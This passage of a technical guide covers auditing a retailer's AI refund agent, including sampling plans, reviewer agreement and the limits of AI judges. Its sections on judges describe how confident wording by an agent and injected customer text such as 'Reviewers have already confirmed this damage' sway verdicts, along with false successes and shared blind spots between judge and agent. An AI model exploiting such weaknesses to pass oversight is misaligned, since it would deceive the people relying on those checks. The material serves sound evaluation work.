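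To check claim 3, that every amount and eligibility ruling follows R-4, the auditor first has to settle her doubt about the order database. The retailer's access settings let the agent change an order's return status and add notes, but not change prices, products or dates. Her program therefore ignores the status and the notes.

The program applies the checkable parts of R-4 to all 12,000 requests. It can fully check the decisions on 9,600. For the other 2,400, which depend on judgement, it can check the amount and the deadline but not the damage. It finds 18 mismatches, all among the 9,600.

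| Mismatches | Cause | Who was right |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The checker's policy table was out of date | The agent |
| 6 | The agent misapplied R-4 | The checker |

The auditor works through each of the 18 by hand from the text of R-4 and the original records. In 12 of them, the customer had returned refurbished goods between 15 and 30 days after delivery. The version of R-4 in force allowed 30 days, but the checker's table still had the previous version's 14 days. The agent was right to approve these refunds. In the other six, the records and the current policy both support the checker. In one, for example, the agent counted the return period from the date of the order instead of the date of delivery, and refused a customer who was in time.

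If she had reported all 18 as the agent's errors, she would have tripled its error count. The checker was wrong about only 12 of the 9,594 correct decisions, or 0.13 per cent, but when an agent makes very few errors, even a very accurate checker can produce more false alarms than real findings. A known-good case of refurbished goods returned on day 20 would have exposed the old table before the run.

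After correcting the table and clearing the 12 cases, the auditor still has to run all 12,000 requests again, because the old table could also have hidden errors. If the agent had wrongly refused a refurbished item on day 20, the checker would have marked the refusal correct. With the correct table, only the six mismatches remain.

Six errors in 9,600 decisions is a rate of about 0.06 per cent, but claim 3 allows none, so the errors contradict it. Because the program checked every decision, the auditor can give the retailer the order numbers of the six decisions to correct. The program also found no errors in the amounts or deadlines of the 2,400 judgement decisions, but that is no evidence that the agent judged the damage correctly.

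## How many decisions to examine by hand

To find out whether the refund agent judged damage correctly, people have to look at the photographs and read the customers' messages. At ten minutes a case, examining all 2,400 judgement decisions in the hypothetical month would take 400 hours. Claim 4 allows up to 2 per cent of these decisions to be wrong and requires 95 per cent confidence, so the auditor can examine a sample if she draws it properly and makes it large enough.

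### When to examine every decision

A sample may have a lower error rate than the full set it was drawn from. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, allows auditors to accept this risk only when the time and cost of examining everything justify it, given the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, they must examine everything.

If a program can do the checking, sampling saves almost nothing. The auditor's program checked all 9,600 factual decisions and found six errors. A random sample of 149 decisions would have had only a 9 per cent chance of including any of them.

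She should also examine every decision where a single error could do serious harm. If some customers reported that a heater caught fire, a careless refusal could hide a safety warning. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, and to leave those items out of the population they sample.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor numbers the 2,400 decisions on the list she has already reconciled with the request queue, and has a computer pick at random from the whole month, so that every decision has the same chance of selection. She keeps the random seed, the number that started the selection, so that someone else can repeat the draw. The operating team should hand over its records before it learns which cases she has drawn.

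An auditor can't estimate an error rate from hand-picked cases. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), which US government auditors use, allows auditors to select items by judgement, but some of these selections support a conclusion only about the items tested. If the auditor picks the 50 most suspicious refusals and finds five wrong, she can't infer that 10 per cent of refusals are wrong. She also can't infer from 149 good decisions chosen by the operating team that few are wrong. Hand-picking is still a good way to find errors for the retailer to correct. Claim 4 allows at most 48 errors, so finding 49 by any method, including hand-picking, would disprove it.

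She can also divide the decisions into strata, or groups with similar risk, and draw a random sample from each. This lets her examine a larger share of the riskier groups, but she then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose 400 of the decisions concern fragile goods, and she examines 100 of those and 100 of the other 2,000. She finds five errors among the fragile goods and one among the rest. The estimate for the month is 20 errors in each group, or 1.7 per cent of all 2,400 decisions. Without the weights, six errors in 200 would suggest 3 per cent. Both figures are estimates, and she would need a separate calculation for stratified samples to get an upper bound.

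Choosing the quickest cases can seriously mislead a reviewer. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) tested this by replaying completed benchmark results. On tau-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks first used only 11.5 per cent of the cost, but never covered the three customer service domains in the required proportions. In four of the five comparisons where one agent really was ahead by more than 5 percentage points, the cheap subset gave the wrong answer. The test involved only four agents, but a reviewer who starts with the shortest email threads would take the same risk.

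### Why the sample is 149

Suppose a share *p* of the decisions is wrong. One decision drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* decisions in a sample are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be at most 5 per cent when *p* is 2 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) = −2.996 ÷ −0.0202 = 148.3

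She therefore needs 149 decisions, all of them correct. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 25 hours.

The formula assumes a very large population. An exact calculation for 2,400 decisions would require only about five fewer reviews, and a month with 240,000 judgement decisions would still need 149 reviews. A rule such as "review 10 per cent" therefore works poorly, because it requires too many reviews for a large batch and too few for a small one.

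A plan that allows no errors requires examining the fewest decisions, but it often fails a good agent. The table compares it with plans that allow one or two errors. All three have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a batch in which 2 per cent of decisions are wrong.

| Errors allowed | Decisions to examine | Chance of passing if 0.5% are wrong | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
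| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 39% |

If the auditor expects about 1 per cent of the decisions to be wrong, the smallest sample will probably fail to support a true claim. She should consider this before choosing a plan, since the extra reviews may be worth doing to avoid an inconclusive result.

### Why financial auditors often examine fewer

Auditors call this method attribute sampling, because each item either has an attribute, such as an approval, or lacks it. Their samples are often smaller than 149. The PCAOB gives the example of 60 items with no deviations, which it considers enough to support a tolerable rate of 5 per cent. GAO uses 45 items at 90 per cent confidence and 58 at 95 per cent, again with no deviations and a tolerable rate of 5 per cent. An audit guide from HUD OIG (2011), the US housing department's inspector general, accepts exception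 rates of 5 to 10 per cent.

These figures come from the same mathematics with a looser limit. If the auditor examined 60 refund decisions and found no errors, she could conclude only that at most 4.9 per cent of the 2,400 decisions, or about 117, were wrong.

Financial auditors can also accept more risk in a sample because they have other evidence. The PCAOB gives a formula in which the allowable risk in the sample is the overall risk divided by the product of the chances that errors arise, that controls miss them and that other tests miss them. If an auditor assumes that a serious misstatement exists, wants an overall risk of 5 per cent, and thinks that the controls and her other tests would each miss it half the time, the allowable risk in the sample is 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 20 per cent. At that risk and a 2 per cent limit, 80 refund decisions would be enough. But the refund agent's auditor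 has no other good test of its judgement about damage, so the risk in the sample can be no higher than the overall risk.

### One error in 149

The auditor draws 149 decisions, and the reviewers find one error, in which the agent refused a customer whose photographs clearly show a cracked blender jug. One in 149 is 0.7 per cent. At that rate, about 16 of the month's decisions would be wrong. The operating team may well argue that this rate is comfortably below 2 per cent.

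But a sample with one error could easily come from a worse batch. To find out how much worse, the auditor calculates the 95 per cent upper bound. This is the error rate at which a sample of 149 would have no more than one error only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁴⁹ + 149p(1 − p)¹⁴⁸ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no errors and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is about 3.1 per cent, or 75 of the 2,400 decisions. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints figures from the American accountants' institute, gives a similar figure of 3.2 per cent for one error in a sample of 150.

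The upper bound is above the 2 per cent limit, so the sample does not support claim 4. The best estimate is well below the limit, so the claim is undecidable rather than contradicted.

In the PCAOB's example, which uses a 5 per cent limit, no deviations in 60 items may be acceptable and two or more may not be, but the example does not cover exactly one. In the same table, the upper bound for one deviation in 60 is 7.7 per cent, which is above the limit, so one is too many at this level of confidence.

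### Adding cases after seeing an error

The plan that allows one error needs 236 decisions, so the auditor may be tempted to examine another 87 and accept the claim if they are all correct. She would then have one error in 236, which looks like a pass. But her chance of accepting a batch with 2 per cent errors would no longer be 5 per cent. She has two ways to accept it:

- The first 149 are all correct, which has a probability of 4.9 per cent.
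- The first 149 contain one error and the next 87 contain none, which has a probability of 2.6 per cent.

The total is 7.5 per cent. Under a true 236-decision plan, the auditor would examine the last 87 decisions every time, and would sometimes find two or more errors there after the first 149 were clean. If she examines the last 87 only to give the agent a second chance after a bad start, she never finds those errors.

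She can avoid this by fixing the plan before she sees any results. She could examine all 236 decisions and allow one error, or she could use a two-stage plan. In the two-stage plan, she starts with 180 decisions and accepts the claim if they are all correct. If exactly one is wrong, she examines 70 more and accepts only if all of those are correct. The total chance of accepting a batch with 2 per cent errors is then just under 5 per cent. The first sample has to be larger than it would be without a second stage, because the second stage gives a bad batch another chance to be accepted.

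GAO similarly considers it generally inappropriate for auditors to expand a sample unless they planned to, and forbids them to judge the enlarged sample by the standard tables. Research on AI evaluation has the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how they handled optional stopping and which analyses they specified in advance.

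### Errors that come in groups

Wrong decisions often share a cause. If the agent mistakes a reflection on one model of kettle for a scratch, it may get every claim about that kettle wrong. Decisions made with the same prompt or model version can also be wrong for the same reason.

This matters if the auditor draws decisions in groups. Reviewers might find it quicker to learn about one product and then judge five claims about it, so she might pick products at random and take five decisions from each. Five decisions about the same kettle tell her less than five about different products. The design effect measures how much larger the sample has to be:

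design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of decisions in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, the agent gets either all or none of the decisions in a group right. With groups of 5 and ρ of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the auditor needs 298 decisions instead of 149.

If she draws 149 individual decisions at random from the full list, she doesn't need this correction for a claim about the month, because each wrong decision has the same chance of selection whether or not it shares a cause with others. She would need it for a claim about next month, when the retailer may sell different kettles.

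The value of 0.25 has some basis in measurement. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task. It was 0.25 for tau2-bench customer service tasks and as high as 0.81 for one set of web tasks. In the worst case, 520 runs of 13 command-line tasks gave about as much information as 30 independent runs. Refund decisions for one product may be more or less correlated than repeated attempts at one task, so the retailer should estimate its own ρ from earlier reviews. It needs several decisions per product for this, since *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) warns that such estimates are less reliable with few trials per task.

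Ignoring the correlation between runs of the same task can make a result look safer than it is. A standard method that treats runs as independent is meant to exceed its error limit at most 5 per cent of the time. On another set of web tasks, it exceeded the limit 17.5 per cent of the time when Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks. They could not reproduce the failure in simulations, so it may need unusual conditions, but the web data had the features that cause concern, namely few tasks, many runs of each and a high correlation.

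Because errors can share a cause, the auditor should also check the agent's other decisions about the blender model after finding the wrongly refused one. She reports any errors she finds there so that the retailer can correct them, but leaves them out of the sample's error count.

### When the prompt or model changes in mid-month

Suppose the team rewrites the agent's prompt halfway through the month. The agent gets 6 of the first 1,200 judgement decisions wrong, and 42 of the next 1,200. Over the whole month, exactly 2 per cent are wrong, so claim 4 is true. But the error rate was 0.5 per cent under the old prompt and 3.5 per cent under the new one, which the retailer is still using.

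A random sample from the whole month can support a claim about the month's average, but not about either prompt. About 75 of the 149 decisions would come from each half, and even if all 75 are correct, the upper bound on that half's error rate is about 4 per cent. To judge each prompt, the auditor has to treat the halves as separate populations and draw nearly 149 decisions from each.

GAO has a similar rule for organisations with several offices. An auditor may treat the offices as one population if their controls belong to one overall system, but should consider how uniform the controls are and whether an office can change them. If the offices are separate populations, each needs its own sample. Before sampling the refund agent's decisions, the auditor can check the receipts for changes in the model and prompt identifiers.

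### When expert reviewers disagree

The calculations so far assume that the reviewers are always right. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise an error, so a larger sample doesn't reduce this risk.

Reviewers who can see the agent's decision may go along with it. If they miss half of its errors, a batch with 2 per cent errors will look like one with 1 per cent, and the 149-decision plan would pass it 22 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Blind double review prevents this by hiding the agent's decision and stated reason from both reviewers, and each reviewer's ruling from the other.

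Reviewers' mistakes can also make the agent look worse than it is. A single reviewer who misjudges 3 per cent of cases would mark even a perfect agent wrong in four or five of the 149 cases, leaving it only a 1 per cent chance of passing. With two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, the expected number of correct decisions marked as errors falls to about 0.4, but a perfect agent would still have about a one in three chance of failing. This calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, but a blurred photograph could mislead all three.

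The auditor should therefore re-examine every apparent error using the original photographs and messages. She should also re-examine a random selection of the cases where the reviewers agreed with the agent, because rechecking only the apparent errors can lower the error count but can't raise it.

The share of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. If each approves three quarters of the requests, chance alone would produce agreement in 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

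kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 90 per cent would give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even a kappa of 1 would not guarantee that the reviewers are right, because they may share a misunderstanding of R-4. If the reviewers disagree on 10 per cent of cases, the auditor can hardly measure a 2 per cent error rate, and the retailer may need to clarify what "damaged" means.

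The auditor has to decide beforehand how to count any cases that remain in dispute after a third person has looked at them. If three of the 149 cases were still in dispute and she counted them as errors, the total would rise from one to four, and the upper bound from 3.1 to about 6 per cent. She could instead count the agent as right wherever R-4 reasonably permits either decision, but she should then report how many cases she treated this way.

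### What agent benchmarks need

Researchers who test agents also ask how many cases are enough, but usually to decide which of two agents is better. Huang measured how much of a benchmark an evaluator has to run to reach the same conclusion as running all of it. He required few wrong conclusions, coverage of every group of tasks, and a clear answer in at least three quarters of comparisons. To meet these requirements, an evaluator had to run 15 per cent of the tasks in AppWorld, 25 per cent in tau-bench and 90 per cent in SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-bench Lite, even 95 per cent was not enough.

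With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, the method rarely led to a wrong conclusion, but it left 94 per cent of comparisons unresolved, which was the main obstacle. An auditor whose plan returns "undecidable" for most true claims would have the same difficulty.

Small differences between agents are especially hard to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points, and 36 runs to detect 1 point. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs, whereas halving the tolerable error rate in the auditor's zero-error plan, from 2 to 1 per cent, only doubles the sample, from 149 to 299.

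Benchmark evaluators also often run each task several times, which closeout doesn't require. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ N) ÷ M

Here *M* is the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs of each. More runs per task reduce only the second part. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80 per cent of the time on the rest. With 100 tasks run once each, the standard error of its score (the typical sampling error) is 4.8 percentage points. Running each task ten times reduces this to 2.9, but running 1,000 different tasks once each reduces it to 1.5. Re-running 149 requests would show the auditor how consistent the refund agent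 is, but would reveal nothing about the other 2,251 decisions.

Adding more tasks doesn't always make a result much more reliable. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) scored the reliability of rankings from 22 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because a model's performance depends on its harness and each benchmark used only a few harnesses. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the scores for the model rankings by at most about 0.1. The auditor's sample likewise covers one agent in one harness, so the retailer can't carry the result over if it moves the same model to a new harness.

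### Why a sample misses rare disasters

If one of the 2,400 decisions was disastrous, such as a refusal that dismissed a report of a dangerous battery, a random sample of 149 would have only a 6 per cent chance of including it. The auditor could correctly find that fewer than 2 per cent of the decisions were wrong and still miss the most serious error.

A clean sample is equally weak evidence of how often such failures will happen in future. If the agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 149 has a 98.5 per cent chance of containing no such failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she would need 29,956 decisions without a disaster, more than the agent makes in two months.

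She has to look for these failures directly. A program can search all 2,400 requests for words such as "fire", "shock" or "burn", and a person can read every case it finds. Customers may describe a danger in other words, so the search will miss some cases. The retailer can reduce the remaining risk by sending any report of an injury to a person before the agent decides.

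## What an AI judge adds as evidence

The auditor's reviewers have read 149 of the refund agent's 2,400 judgement decisions in the hypothetical month. An AI judge, a language model that gives verdicts, could read them all in less than three hours at the speed Advani measured, about four seconds a case.

The auditor's software turns each case into text containing the customer's request, the agent's tool calls, their results and the final reply. It adds instructions, and perhaps the policy and the photographs, and sends everything to the AI judge. The judge returns a verdict or a score, and the software flags every case whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The judge usually has no information beyond what the software sends, so it can't detect that a payment was left out or that a photograph was shrunk until a crack disappeared. AI models also often miss alterations to a record.

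### Why the judge needs every step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested AI judges on a simulated refund desk. Mohammadi made 300 copies of a scripted agent's correct runs and planted one fault in each. In some copies, the agent paid the refund without checking eligibility but sent the customer the same reply as in the correct run.

A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the faults in the four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because the text it read was identical, so these flags don't show that it detected the faults. It raised false alarms on 33 of the 100 clean runs.

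When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, the model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the clean runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model always flagged one of the four, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. A smaller model flagged every clean run. Planted faults in a scripted desk are more clear-cut than an agent's own mistakes, so these catch rates may not hold for real refunds. Comparing faulty runs with clean ones is still a good way to test any judge.

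### Judges that believe confident agents

Advani tested whether judges can tell false successes from real ones, using AUROC as the measure. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In one test, five judge models assessed runs from tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark, using five prompts. One prompt gave the judge a checklist, another told it to go through the run turn by turn, and a third left out the agent's final message. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never had, made no real difference.

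Confident language seems to have misled the judges. Three of them rated runs that ended with words such as "successfully" as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever had happened in the run. The simple classifiers that Advani trained on the wording of runs reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. In the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, a classifier found 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 per cent.

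The judges in this test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models seem to do better. Gan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5 on tau2-bench. But their test included failures that the agent admitted, which are easier to spot. Claude Sonnet 5 also gave a usable answer on only 741 of 1,280 runs.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested language models as judges of 292 web agent runs that experts had labelled. Of the runs the models judged successful, between 11 and 23 per cent had failed. The models were also poor at noticing unintended side effects, with F1 scores of 27 to 34 per cent. A judge like this could easily miss that the refund agent had also cancelled the customer's other order.

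None of these tests required a judge to decide whether the kettle in a photograph was damaged. The auditor can detect false successes from the payment record, so she mainly needs help detecting damage, and she would have to measure a judge's accuracy on that herself.

### How much reviewing a judge can take over

Gan and colleagues developed a way to certify how much of a review queue a judge can handle. It uses two thresholds. The system rejects runs that score below the lower one as failures, releases runs that score above the upper one as successes, and leaves the rest for a person to review. The error budget is the highest acceptable share of wrong verdicts among the runs the judge rejects, or among those it releases.

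To set a threshold, the group tests 40 candidates on runs with known outcomes. For each candidate, a program repeatedly draws whole tasks at random and recalculates the share of wrong verdicts. It accepts the candidate only if that share stays within the allowed limit in nearly every draw, and then picks the accepted threshold that covers the most runs.

The program draws whole tasks because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Under the simpler method, which ignored this, a judge appeared able to handle 98 per cent of one set of web runs with a 20 per cent budget, but the method broke its limit in 17.5 per cent of resamples.

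With a 10 per cent budget, a small judge the group had trained could handle 30 per cent of the tau2-bench runs and 59 per cent of one set of web runs. At six minutes a run, that would save about 30 hours of reviewing per 1,000 tau2-bench runs and 59 hours per 1,000 web runs. GPT-5.6 Sol could handle 70 per cent of the web runs but none of the tau2-bench runs. Rescaling its scores wouldn't help, because the method depends only on how the judge ranks the runs.

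These certificates all cover rejecting failures, but closeout requires releasing correct decisions. With a 10 per cent budget, Gan and colleagues could not certify any releases on any of their seven sets of runs. With a 20 per cent budget, they could certify releases only on tau2-bench, where one judge could release 27 per cent of the runs.

Releases were hard to certify partly because most of the runs in every set had failed. The refund agent is right much more often, so releasing all its decisions would probably meet a 10 per cent error budget. But claim 4 allows only 2 per cent. To show that the released decisions meet that limit, the auditor would need to check at least 149 of them against known answers and find no errors, which is as many as she needs without a judge. A retailer might save work in later months by reusing the labelled cases, provided the agent, the judge and the requests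 stayed much the same.

### Verdicts with evidence attached

An AI judge that returns only a score gives the auditor nothing to check. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns its evidence with each verdict. One language model breaks the agent's work into claims. Another writes the requirements for the final result from the task, without reading the agent's account, so the agent can't make the task easier by redefining it. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result.

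An ordinary program then combines the results, so no model can award a pass by itself. The system stores the evidence so that a person can repeat the checks. If the record of the run is the only evidence for the final result, the system marks that result "unverified".

The group tested the system on 36 command-line tasks that an agent had passed on some of its five attempts and failed on others. The system ranked a passing attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but gave only scores. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, which may have favoured a system with few possible verdicts. In a separate case, the system tested 4,083 inputs and found one that broke a program the benchmark had given full marks.

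In two of the six misses, the system verified a failed attempt because its checks relied on the state the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only passing attempt after reading a requirement too literally, and in the last two it couldn't run the decisive check. Runs also took about ten times as long when an agent used the system while working.

For the refund agent, a verdict of this kind could cite the carrier's record for the delivery date and point to an apparent crack in a photograph. The auditor could then check the verdict quickly. But no program can settle whether the mark is damage or a reflection, so that part would still be a model's judgment.

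### Tests that run while the agent works

Some judges score a run after every step, so that software can stop it early. Frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit this risk with a sequential test, which stays valid however many times the software checks. After each step *t*, it calculates a ratio:

M(t) = probability of the scores so far if the run will fail ÷ probability of the scores so far if it will succeed

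The software flags the run if the ratio ever passes a threshold, which is set using labelled successful runs so that only a chosen share of successful runs should be flagged. On one set of questions, with that share set at 40 per cent, the raw scores caught 84 per cent of failures but led to false alarms on 60 per cent of successful runs. E-valuator caught 78 per cent of failures, with false alarms on 31 per cent of successful runs. The method needs a few hundred labelled runs, and the group tested it only on mathematics and question answering, with older judges.

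The guarantee limits false alarms, but an auditor at closeout worries more about missed errors. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can reverse the test to limit missed errors instead. By their formula, limiting misses to 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 29 decisions known to be wrong. If 1 per cent of the refund agent's judgement decisions were wrong, people would have to read about 2,900 to find that many. The auditor could plant errors instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to errors like the planted ones.

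### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The share of decisions that a judge flags is not the share that are wrong, because it flags some sound decisions and misses some wrong ones. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the two sources of flags:

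flag rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose a judge catches 70 per cent of the refund agent's wrong decisions and flags 3 per cent of its sound ones. It flags 88 of the 2,400 judgement decisions, or 3.67 per cent. The formula gives an error rate of 0.67 ÷ 67, or about 1 per cent, which is 24 wrong decisions. The judge would have caught 17 of them and missed 7, and the other 71 flags would be false alarms.

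This estimate is well below the 2 per cent limit, but it depends heavily on the false-flag rate:

| False-flag rate | Estimated share of wrong decisions | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 59 |
| 3% | 1.0% | 24 |
| 4% | −0.5% | Below zero |

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction and sets negative results to zero. Here that would mean reporting no errors, although the auditor has already found one in the sample.

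*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both the judge's rates from cases that people have labelled, and reporting a confidence interval. If the auditor tested the judge on 300 sound decisions and it flagged nine, its false-flag rate could plausibly be between 1.4 and 5.6 per cent. A rate below about 2.3 per cent would put the estimate above the limit. To measure the rate to within half a percentage point, she would need about 4,500 sound decisions, nearly twice the number of judgement decisions the agent makes in a month.

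Even if she knew both rates exactly, the number of false flags would vary by chance. The 95 per cent upper bound would then be about 46 wrong decisions, just below the 48 that claim 4 allows, so any uncertainty about the rates could push it above that limit. A weaker judge would make the estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate's variance grows with the inverse square of the gap between the catch rate and the false-flag rate, and that the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one.

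The judge therefore can't certify that the system meets the 2 per cent limit here, but it can help people find errors faster. People could read the 88 flagged decisions in about 15 hours and would expect to find 17 errors. Finding as many by reading decisions at random would take about 280 hours.

The auditor could also combine the judge with a sample. People would read all 88 flagged decisions and a random sample of the 2,312 unflagged ones. If they found 17 errors among the flagged decisions, the unflagged ones could contain up to 31, or 1.3 per cent, without breaking the limit. A sample of 222 with no errors would be enough to support the claim that they contain no more than that, bringing the total to 310 readings. If the unflagged decisions contained seven errors, the month would pass about half the time. A plain random sample of 313 that allows two errors would pass the same month 39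 per cent of the time.

This conclusion is based on what people read, so it doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. But the combined plan still can't support claim 4 this month, because the auditor has already seen an error in her sample.

### Blind spots the judge shares with the agent

The correction assumes that the judge catches the agent's real errors as often as it caught the errors in its test. This assumption may fail if the judge and the agent make the same mistakes. Suppose both mistake a hairline crack for a reflection. The agent wrongly refuses the customer, the judge agrees, and the estimated error rate stays low.

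*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The retailer should therefore choose a judge from a different developer than the agent's, though this won't remove the risk of shared mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 models that those with different developers or architectures can still make the same mistakes.

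AI judges on a panel can also make the same mistakes. In experiments with a cooperative card game, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model were wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Mixing models removed the shared errors that came from using a single model, but some cases were hard for all of them. Three AI judges approving the same refusal is therefore weaker evidence than three independent reviewers approving it.

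### Text that sways the judge

The agent and the customer both write text that goes into the record, and that text can influence the judge's verdict. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, 20 to 25 per cent of verdicts changed. His classifiers were about as vulnerable as the judges. A customer could also write "Reviewers have already confirmed this damage" in a complaint, and the judge might accept it as fact.

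The auditor can leave out the agent's decision and stated reason, have the judge rule on the claim itself, and use a program to compare the judge's ruling with the agent's. Removing text helps only partly. The best judge in Advani's test improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when he removed the agent's closing message, and the customer's complaint has to stay in because it is evidence. To see how easily the judge is swayed, the auditor can add misleading sentences to cases with known answers and count how many verdicts change.

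### Before a verdict counts as evidence

A judge needs written criteria. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a model rated an agent's medical diagnoses. Without clinical guidelines, its ratings did not differ significantly between right and wrong diagnoses, but with them the difference was clear. The full system, which gathered more evidence on uncertain cases, reached an AUROC above 0.94. The test covered only three diseases, and a shop's policy is rarely as detailed as a clinical guideline. If R-4 doesn't define damage, the judge will have to use its own definition.

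The judge's findings also have to reach someone. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's food-ordering agent. The AI judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or in order confirmation, and filed 113 of them under brand voice. The automatic gate passed all 220 conversations because it didn't use the judge's scores. In one batch of 100, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none, so the correction formula had no flags to use.

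Before the auditor uses a judge's verdicts on the refund agent, she should require the following:

- She fixes the judge's model version, instructions and threshold before it reads any of the month's cases.
- The judge gets the version of R-4 in force, the photographs and messages the agent received, and dates and amounts from records the agent can't edit.
- It has a category for every condition it must check, cites its evidence and can answer "can't tell".
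- She measures its catch rate and false-flag rate separately, on real cases that people have settled and on planted errors paired with their clean originals.
- A person reads every flagged or undecided case before anyone counts it as an error, and also reads a random sample of the cases the judge passed.
- She repeats the measurements when the retailer changes the agent, the judge or the kinds of goods it sells.

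## Deciding whether to close the workflow

The auditor in the hypothetical case has now tested all four claims about the refund agent's month, and she puts the results in one table.

| Claim | Evidence and its writers | Verdict | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The log and the payments agree | Agent's log (harness); payment record (processor) | Contradicted | 10 approved refunds unpaid; 3 refunds paid twice |
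| 2. Every refund above $200 had a matching grant | Payment record (processor); grant log (authorisation server) | Contradicted | 2 refunds without a grant; 1 undecidable because the retailer lost an hour of the grant log |
| 3. Every amount and eligibility ruling follows R-4 | Agent's log (harness); order database (order system) | Contradicted | 6 wrong rulings |
| 4. At most 2% of the judgement decisions are wrong, at 95% confidence | Rulings on 149 random decisions (independent reviewers) | Undecidable | 1 error found; the error rate could be as high as 3.1% |

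The evidence supports none of the four claims, but the month was not a disaster. Claims 1 to 3 allow no exceptions, and the auditor found 21 among the month's 12,000 decisions. Zhao gives only a verdict on each claim and does not offer these verdicts as assurance opinions, so the auditor needs another rule to turn the four verdicts into one decision about the workflow.

### Four possible outcomes

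| Outcome | When it applies | What happens to the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Close | The evidence supports every claim | The business treats them as final |
| Close with stated exceptions | The auditor has a complete list of exceptions, and the retailer has corrected each one or someone with authority has accepted it | They become final, apart from those on the list |
| Keep open for named evidence | A claim is undecidable, and somebody can still get the evidence that would settle it | They stay provisional, but the retailer corrects known errors at once |
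| Reject | The errors exceed what the retailer can tolerate, nobody can list them, or essential evidence is gone and nobody may accept the gap | People decide the affected requests again |

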